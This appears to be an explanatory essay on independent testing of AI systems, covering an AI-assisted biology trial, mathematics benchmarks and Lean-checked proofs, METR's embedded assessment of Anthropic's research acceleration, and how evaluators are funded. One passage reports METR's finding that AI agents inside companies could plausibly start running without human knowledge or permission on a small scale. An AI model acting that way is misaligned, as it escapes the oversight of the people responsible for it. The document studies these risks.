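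The records also help explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to more successes. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

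The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The work was easier because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph. The trial also provides no evidence about today's models or people with more expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

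### Successes without a denominator

AI's successes in mathematics are easy to see, but controlled tests are rare, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list his four objections. AI companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders have "a numerator without a denominator". The companies often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. It is unclear how much mathematicians guided the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

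These omissions matter because a system that solves ten of 20 problems on its own, for $100 each, could lead to the same announcement as one that solves ten of 10,000 with experts steering it, for $1 million each.

OpenAI's large release on 6 October 2026 partly answered the complaint. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts therefore covered about 9% of the problems, and that rate is far more informative than a list of successes. But it includes partial progress, and OpenAI chose the problems. Outsiders also can't rerun the test, because OpenAI used an internal model.

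First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested AI under conditions that AI companies did not control. For its second round, in June 2026, it collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but never published, and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven. That system used the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which solved four or five, but could also consult models from other companies. OpenAI was the only AI company that agreed to the rules. Expert graders can judge whether a proof is original and well explained, but they have to grade a new set of answers for every new system.

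### A fixed budget for open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, replaces the graders with software. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August. He looked for problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works in a fixed, published harness with mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access or human help. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

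GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra solved the same two in every repeated attempt, six out of six for one and four out of four for the other, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Adamczewski and Bloom also disclose that they mistakenly charged Astra about half the eventual rate, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. This nearly doubled the model's budget. They removed a third solution from the score because it had actually cost $405, which was over budget.

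At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000. Astra solved five conjectures in all when given more attempts and larger budgets, but the total cost exceeded $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

The score probably understates the models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI points out that an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines when translated into Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the original proof could cite. A model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the translation.

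By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This figure includes solutions by anyone under any conditions, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3%. The difference could come from a better model, more computing, more attempts or human help.

### What a proof checker can settle

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in its release after a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the papers in the release did.

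The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is right. Someone has to check that the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid.

A theorem's statement is easy to get wrong in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. If the code also allows zero, the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept the statement as properly written, but will reject any proof of it. OpenAI's release had a different problem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the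 code covered everything.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, passed all four checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers then accepted it.

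Using several checkers matters because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and instructions anyone with a large enough computer needs to repeat the checks. The fastest check took under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

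Some mathematicians now wait for such a check before they publish. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster held back one of several results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, because Lean had not finished verifying it.

Nobody has to trust Anthropic to accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But the Lean files don't record failed attempts, computing costs or who supplied which idea. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, but the code can't be used to check this. The proof would be just as valid if Claude had first failed on a thousand other conjectures, so estimating how often Claude succeeds would still require a test like FrontierMath Erdős.

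### The cost and shelf life of an experiment

Checking even a very large proof takes modest computing resources once the tools exist. Sutherland estimates that the standard check of the Riemann proof needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders may still lack access to a large enough machine. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a bigger one.

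Experiments with people cost far more. Participants in the biology trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials and staff. If the tasks in METR's second trial took two hours each, paying the original rate would have added about $160,000. That is a lot for a small organisation, but the lower rate probably made an expensive experiment less useful.

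Testing a model on FrontierMath Erdős costs up to $20,400, and the benchmark has fewer and fewer usable problems. Once a conjecture's solution enters a model's training data, Epoch AI can drop that conjecture and compare models on the rest. Removing the 17 conjectures solved by late October would leave 51.

Trials with human participants can be outdated before their results appear. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the biology trial ended, and the results came out six months later. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as companies released them. This kept the trial closer to current technology, but the result reflects a changing mixture of models, and nobody can tell how much any one of them helped.

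## Assessments by outsiders with access inside AI companies

METR's trials measured how long individual developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. It is harder to measure how much AI speeds up a whole company's research, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power, or learn nothing from the result. Most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, including the scores of unreleased models, the dates when staff started using them, the number of researchers, and the computing power used for experiments.

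Outsiders can do little with the figures that companies publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the meaning of another claim, that Anthropic's model Mythos had made employees four times as productive. On one reading, Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast. The essay considers the claim very unlikely to be true on that reading, but its author had no internal data to test it.

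Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic supplied the first figures itself and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

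METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

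*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR received more access than it had expected. For example, METR learned when each model had become available to most employees. That date matters because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor. Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove non-public information from the published text, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

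METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the benchmark scores Anthropic gave it. It could not rerun the tests the way Epoch AI had rerun GPQA Diamond.

### Twice as fast as before?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that software or a language model can grade. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding may not apply to more complex work.

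The main published evidence is a graph of scores over time on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The LessWrong user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph with different trend lines (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). The table compares the results.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
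| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a one-time jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with the jump and a ten-week delay before the faster pace | 1.69 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This range quantifies Gregory Lewis's objection to capability scales, because nobody can tell from the scores alone which version of the index to trust.

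METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

dprkay suspects that Mythos, which belongs to a new and larger family of models, brought a one-time jump in scores followed by a more modest acceleration. The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 30. If 6 of the 30 points came from a single jump, the underlying pace is 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one, and next year's gain will probably be nearer 24 than 30. dprkay's own guess is that the pace has recently reached about twice the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

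Someone who saw only the released models could even argue that nothing had changed except for the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public scores but says the unreleased models rule it out. So even the limited data that Anthropic let METR publish settled a question that outsiders could not have settled themselves. The data also surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

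### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, then 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rose only to 1.4 and AI accounted for half the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

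Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. The argument concerns the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, and it borrows an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, because they can't test their extra ideas without it. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. If METR's 80% includes both effects, the part that comes directly from AI is 55% of 80%, or 44%.

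This is partly a dispute about credit, because the company would be buying the extra compute in response to what AI had made possible. But the answer matters to regulators, because the more research compute contributes, the more a limit on it would slow a company down.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is compatible with METR's estimate. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labour and research compute matter equally and compute stays on its previous trend, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to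 roughly ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

The similarity of the two figures, 10 and 12, is weak support for either. Staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Cotra's figure of 10 also depends on how important research compute is, which nobody outside the company can measure.

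### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

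Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

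The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Anyone can challenge the estimate of the pace, as dprkay did, because the AECI graph is public. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take the 80% figure mostly on METR's judgment. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, though METR could still report that it had found none likely to stop further acceleration.

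Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Someone who read the full version might still disagree with METR about AI's share.

### Errors that access revealed

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative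 than "less than two".

The difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses the figure of two. According to Cotra, one of the policy's thresholds applies when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either view.

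METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), which readers could not have discovered from the public report alone.

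In an earlier review, METR assessed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

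Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of employees who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small survey and that readers of the published summary could not have spotted. More broadly, METR objected that the report concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before that point. METR went on to measure any such speedup in the autumn.

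METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to its review, so it published both the original review and an updated one. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first wrote. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. It had done some of this in a 2025 pilot, when it received redacted and unredacted drafts of another risk report and commented on the company's redactions.

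### The terms on which companies take part

Before the Anthropic assessment, METR had tried a similar process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust. According to its Progress Report, the access let METR make that judgement without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

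METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

Companies could also leave at any point before approving their information, and METR would not tell the public. This may have made them more willing to join, but it weakens the result. Readers can't assume that the report includes every company that started, because one with embarrassing data could have left.

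METR acknowledges that needing companies' cooperation affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly to protect its working relationships, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but readers can't tell whether METR would have dropped the same claims about a company whose goodwill it didn't need.

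The terms have varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block it entirely.

| Assessment | Evidence METR used | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Leave silently before approving its information, or redact it |
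| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic had a veto in the October review but made no redactions. It made many redactions to the November assessment, even though METR had stronger rights there. The October review was fairly light and drew on a single document, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A lack of redactions in a report may therefore mean only that the reviewers saw little.

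### Depending on the company's goodwill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Some METR employees have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR's funding is not fully independent of Anthropic.

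METR's later reports answer part of this criticism. While Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR reported that the company had understated its acceleration and might already have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator unwilling to embarrass its host would have had good reason to leave that out. But Anthropic's chief executive was already warning about the same acceleration, so the finding was not entirely unwelcome. METR has yet to show what would happen if it found something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

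Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything, because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic, which kept the power to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. If one friendly evaluator misses or excuses a problem, another may catch it, but Anthropic chooses all of them.

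Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private access can serve as an audit yet. Financial auditors check standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies do not make such claims about risk, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't help work out what a good standard would be. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise are needed as well as access.

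An outsider who doubts METR's assessment can't repeat it unless Anthropic gives them access. Mowshowitz is willing to accept the redactions if METR could not have published without them, but he wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Lawmakers, rather than Anthropic, could then choose other experts to examine the evidence behind the 80%.

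## Who should pay for independent testing

METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, so its donors largely paid for an assessment that investors, regulators and rival AI companies could read for free. Economists call such an assessment a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next person and it is hard to make users pay. People usually buy too little of a public good, since each would rather someone else paid.

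AI companies are the main group with a reason to pay for independent tests themselves, because a good score brings them customers and investors. But they also have the most to gain from influencing the result.

### Why the market buys too little testing

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the problem into a simple economic model. A benchmark's validity, B, depends on how much its maker invests in it, I. Society gains most when the maker chooses the investment that maximises

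V(B) − C(I),

where V is the value of a valid benchmark to everyone and C is the cost. A private maker collects only a fraction α of that value, and so maximises

αV(B) − C(I).

Each extra dollar earns the maker less than it is worth to society, so the maker stops investing too early.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the value grows with the square root of the money spent, so doubling the value takes four times the money. A maker who collects half the value will spend a quarter of the ideal amount, and one who collects a tenth will spend a hundredth.

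The model assumes only that α is below one, without specifying its size, and its conclusion follows directly from that assumption. It also describes benchmark makers who want a return on their money, but university groups and charities build benchmarks without expecting one, so the real shortfall depends on how much these groups are willing to give.

Esposito and Zhang also expect good tests to become more expensive. As a benchmark saturates, only its hardest questions remain useful, and few people can write new ones that hard. Their evidence is pay records for more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. The experts earned about 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter, after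 controlling for field, credentials and experience.

These figures show that hard evaluation work pays more. They are weaker evidence that costs will rise at an accelerating rate as models improve, which would take records of the same kind of work over several years to show. AI can now find many of the errors in a benchmark, which has made that part of the job cheaper. But if experts are this scarce, part of a sudden increase in funding would go to paying the same few people more.

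The model also covers the incentive to influence a test. The more a score affects a company's sales, reputation or treatment by regulators, the more the company gains from steering the benchmark towards things its models do well. It can do this without falsifying anything, by influencing which abilities the benchmark includes or when the makers retire a question.

Most of the testing that developers report is their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The rest came from outsiders, and the same few evaluators and funders appeared repeatedly. In some cases, a developer had funded the evaluator that was helping to test its models.

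### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Starting in 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for false reports and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all of the measurements.

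The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the audit found. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

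Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to do this, which brings the rate down to around 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

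The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and a lenient auditor would still attract more business without random assignment. There is non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped further. In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and checks on auditors' work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

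### How much of this applies to AI

Repeat checks are the easiest measure to apply to AI testing. A second tester can rerun a benchmark with the same model and settings, much as the engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places. Rerunning one test in five would add roughly a fifth to the cost of testing. Paying evaluators for accuracy could also work for such tests, provided that mismatched results aren't just caused by different settings.

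It would not work for a judgement like METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, because nobody has a true value to compare the estimate with. If a pool paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to settle on the conventional answer.

Random assignment needs a supply of qualified auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. But only a few organisations can assess an AI company from the inside, and they have different skills, so a random draw between METR and a specialist in biological weapons would be pointless. More testers are able to rerun ordinary benchmarks, so random assignment could start there.

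The size of the fee matters too. The experiment raised the average fee by almost 90%, enough to cover the cost of the work. Underpayment can also weaken AI testing, because a tester who can't afford enough computing power or expert time will tend to underestimate what a model can do.

Gujarat was an easier setting in two respects, though. Its regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas an AI company that dislikes an evaluator can often decline to take part. The central pool also held money raised for the study, not contributions from the plants. The experiment therefore supports keeping the tested company from choosing the tester or setting the tester's fee, but it didn't test whether a pool financed by the companies would stay independent.

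### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The organisation selling the debt, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang compared one agency's ratings team, which dealt with the business side, with its internal surveillance team. The surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

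An AI evaluator that depends on repeat contracts from a few developers has a similar incentive. The pressure could be greater, since a rating agency serves many issuers and there are only a handful of leading AI companies. AI companies can also refuse an evaluator more easily, because they can sell their models without an outside evaluation, while issuers often need a rating to sell their debt. But for the same reason, hardly any evaluators yet rely on income from routine commercial assessments.

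Investors who pay for ratings have less reason to want flattering ones, but they may want to keep the results to themselves because information is worth more to a trader when others don't have it. If they did, governments and small customers wouldn't see the results.

Company auditing has a different arrangement. In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, and investigates and can fine those firms. Listed companies and securities brokers finance it through a compulsory fee, so none of them can punish the board by withholding money. But listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

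The fee is therefore a precedent for financing a body that checks AI evaluators, but only a partial precedent for financing the evaluations themselves. Thousands of companies share the cost of the PCAOB, but if two AI companies provided nearly all of a testing body's income, either could threaten its budget by lobbying against the fee.

### Who pays now

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donors and most of the amounts they gave. It shows $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. The other donations with published amounts add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the published total for donations of $70,000 or more. General support leaves Epoch free to choose its projects, but losing Coefficient Giving would force it to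 shrink drastically.

Epoch also does paid work for clients that have included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, investment firms, the EU's AI Office and the UK government. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donations don't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It may have nothing to publish from confidential government work.

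METR has a stricter rule. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of companies that develop frontier models. METR says its donors include foundations, pooled funds, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

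Free tokens are worth money, and a company could stop providing them. For some tests, evaluators could afford to buy tokens with grant money instead. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing. At a maximum of $20,400 per model, that would cover about 29 complete runs of FrontierMath Erdős. An evaluator that needs many thousands of long agent runs would use up the same grant much sooner.

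Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position to METR's. Apollo, whose work includes testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour, generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome, and grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in its evaluation.

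Apollo has a good argument for charging AI companies, since donors' money is scarce and the companies can afford it. Its ban on fees tied to the outcome removes the crudest form of pressure. But a company can still decide whether to hire Apollo again, and industrial plants in Gujarat used that same freedom to look for lenient auditors. If a central body assigned the evaluator, Apollo could charge without depending on the client's approval.

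Philanthropists have also tried to expand the field. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on capability evaluation, with a deadline of 1 April 2025, and expected to give each project between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. It described three problems: benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were too easy, the science of evaluation was underdeveloped, and outside evaluators had too little access to models. Coefficient Giving has since closed the call to new applications. Through an earlier call, Open Philanthropy had funded tests that the UK and US government institutes used on new models before release.

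The calls helped fill the gap that the public-good argument predicts. They also show how a donor can shape a field without interfering with any results. Under the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy would pay for a new benchmark only if it tested AI agents on abilities relevant to a global catastrophe. That is reasonable for a charity worried about catastrophes, but a government that wanted to know whether AI could do an accountant's job would have needed another source of funding.

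Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and they also buy some work from outside organizations. The EU's AI Office has hired both METR and Epoch, and the British government has given money to METR and hired Epoch as a consultant. Government contracts and donations make these evaluators less dependent on any one philanthropist.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The most willing funder of a test may be the company being tested, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. The benchmark was expensive to build. Epoch approached several possible funders and agreed terms with OpenAI, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

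OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the problems and nearly all the solutions. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. The agreement also barred Epoch from publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement without permission.

Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced in December that o3 had scored 25%, which the public version of o3 later failed to match. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that an AI company was paying. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that most people had believed the questions and answers would stay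 private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained o3 on the problems, and it had verbally agreed not to, but outsiders had no way to check. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until Epoch had run its own test on problems held back from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Rival developers could also object that OpenAI, unlike them, could study what kind of problem the benchmark contained.

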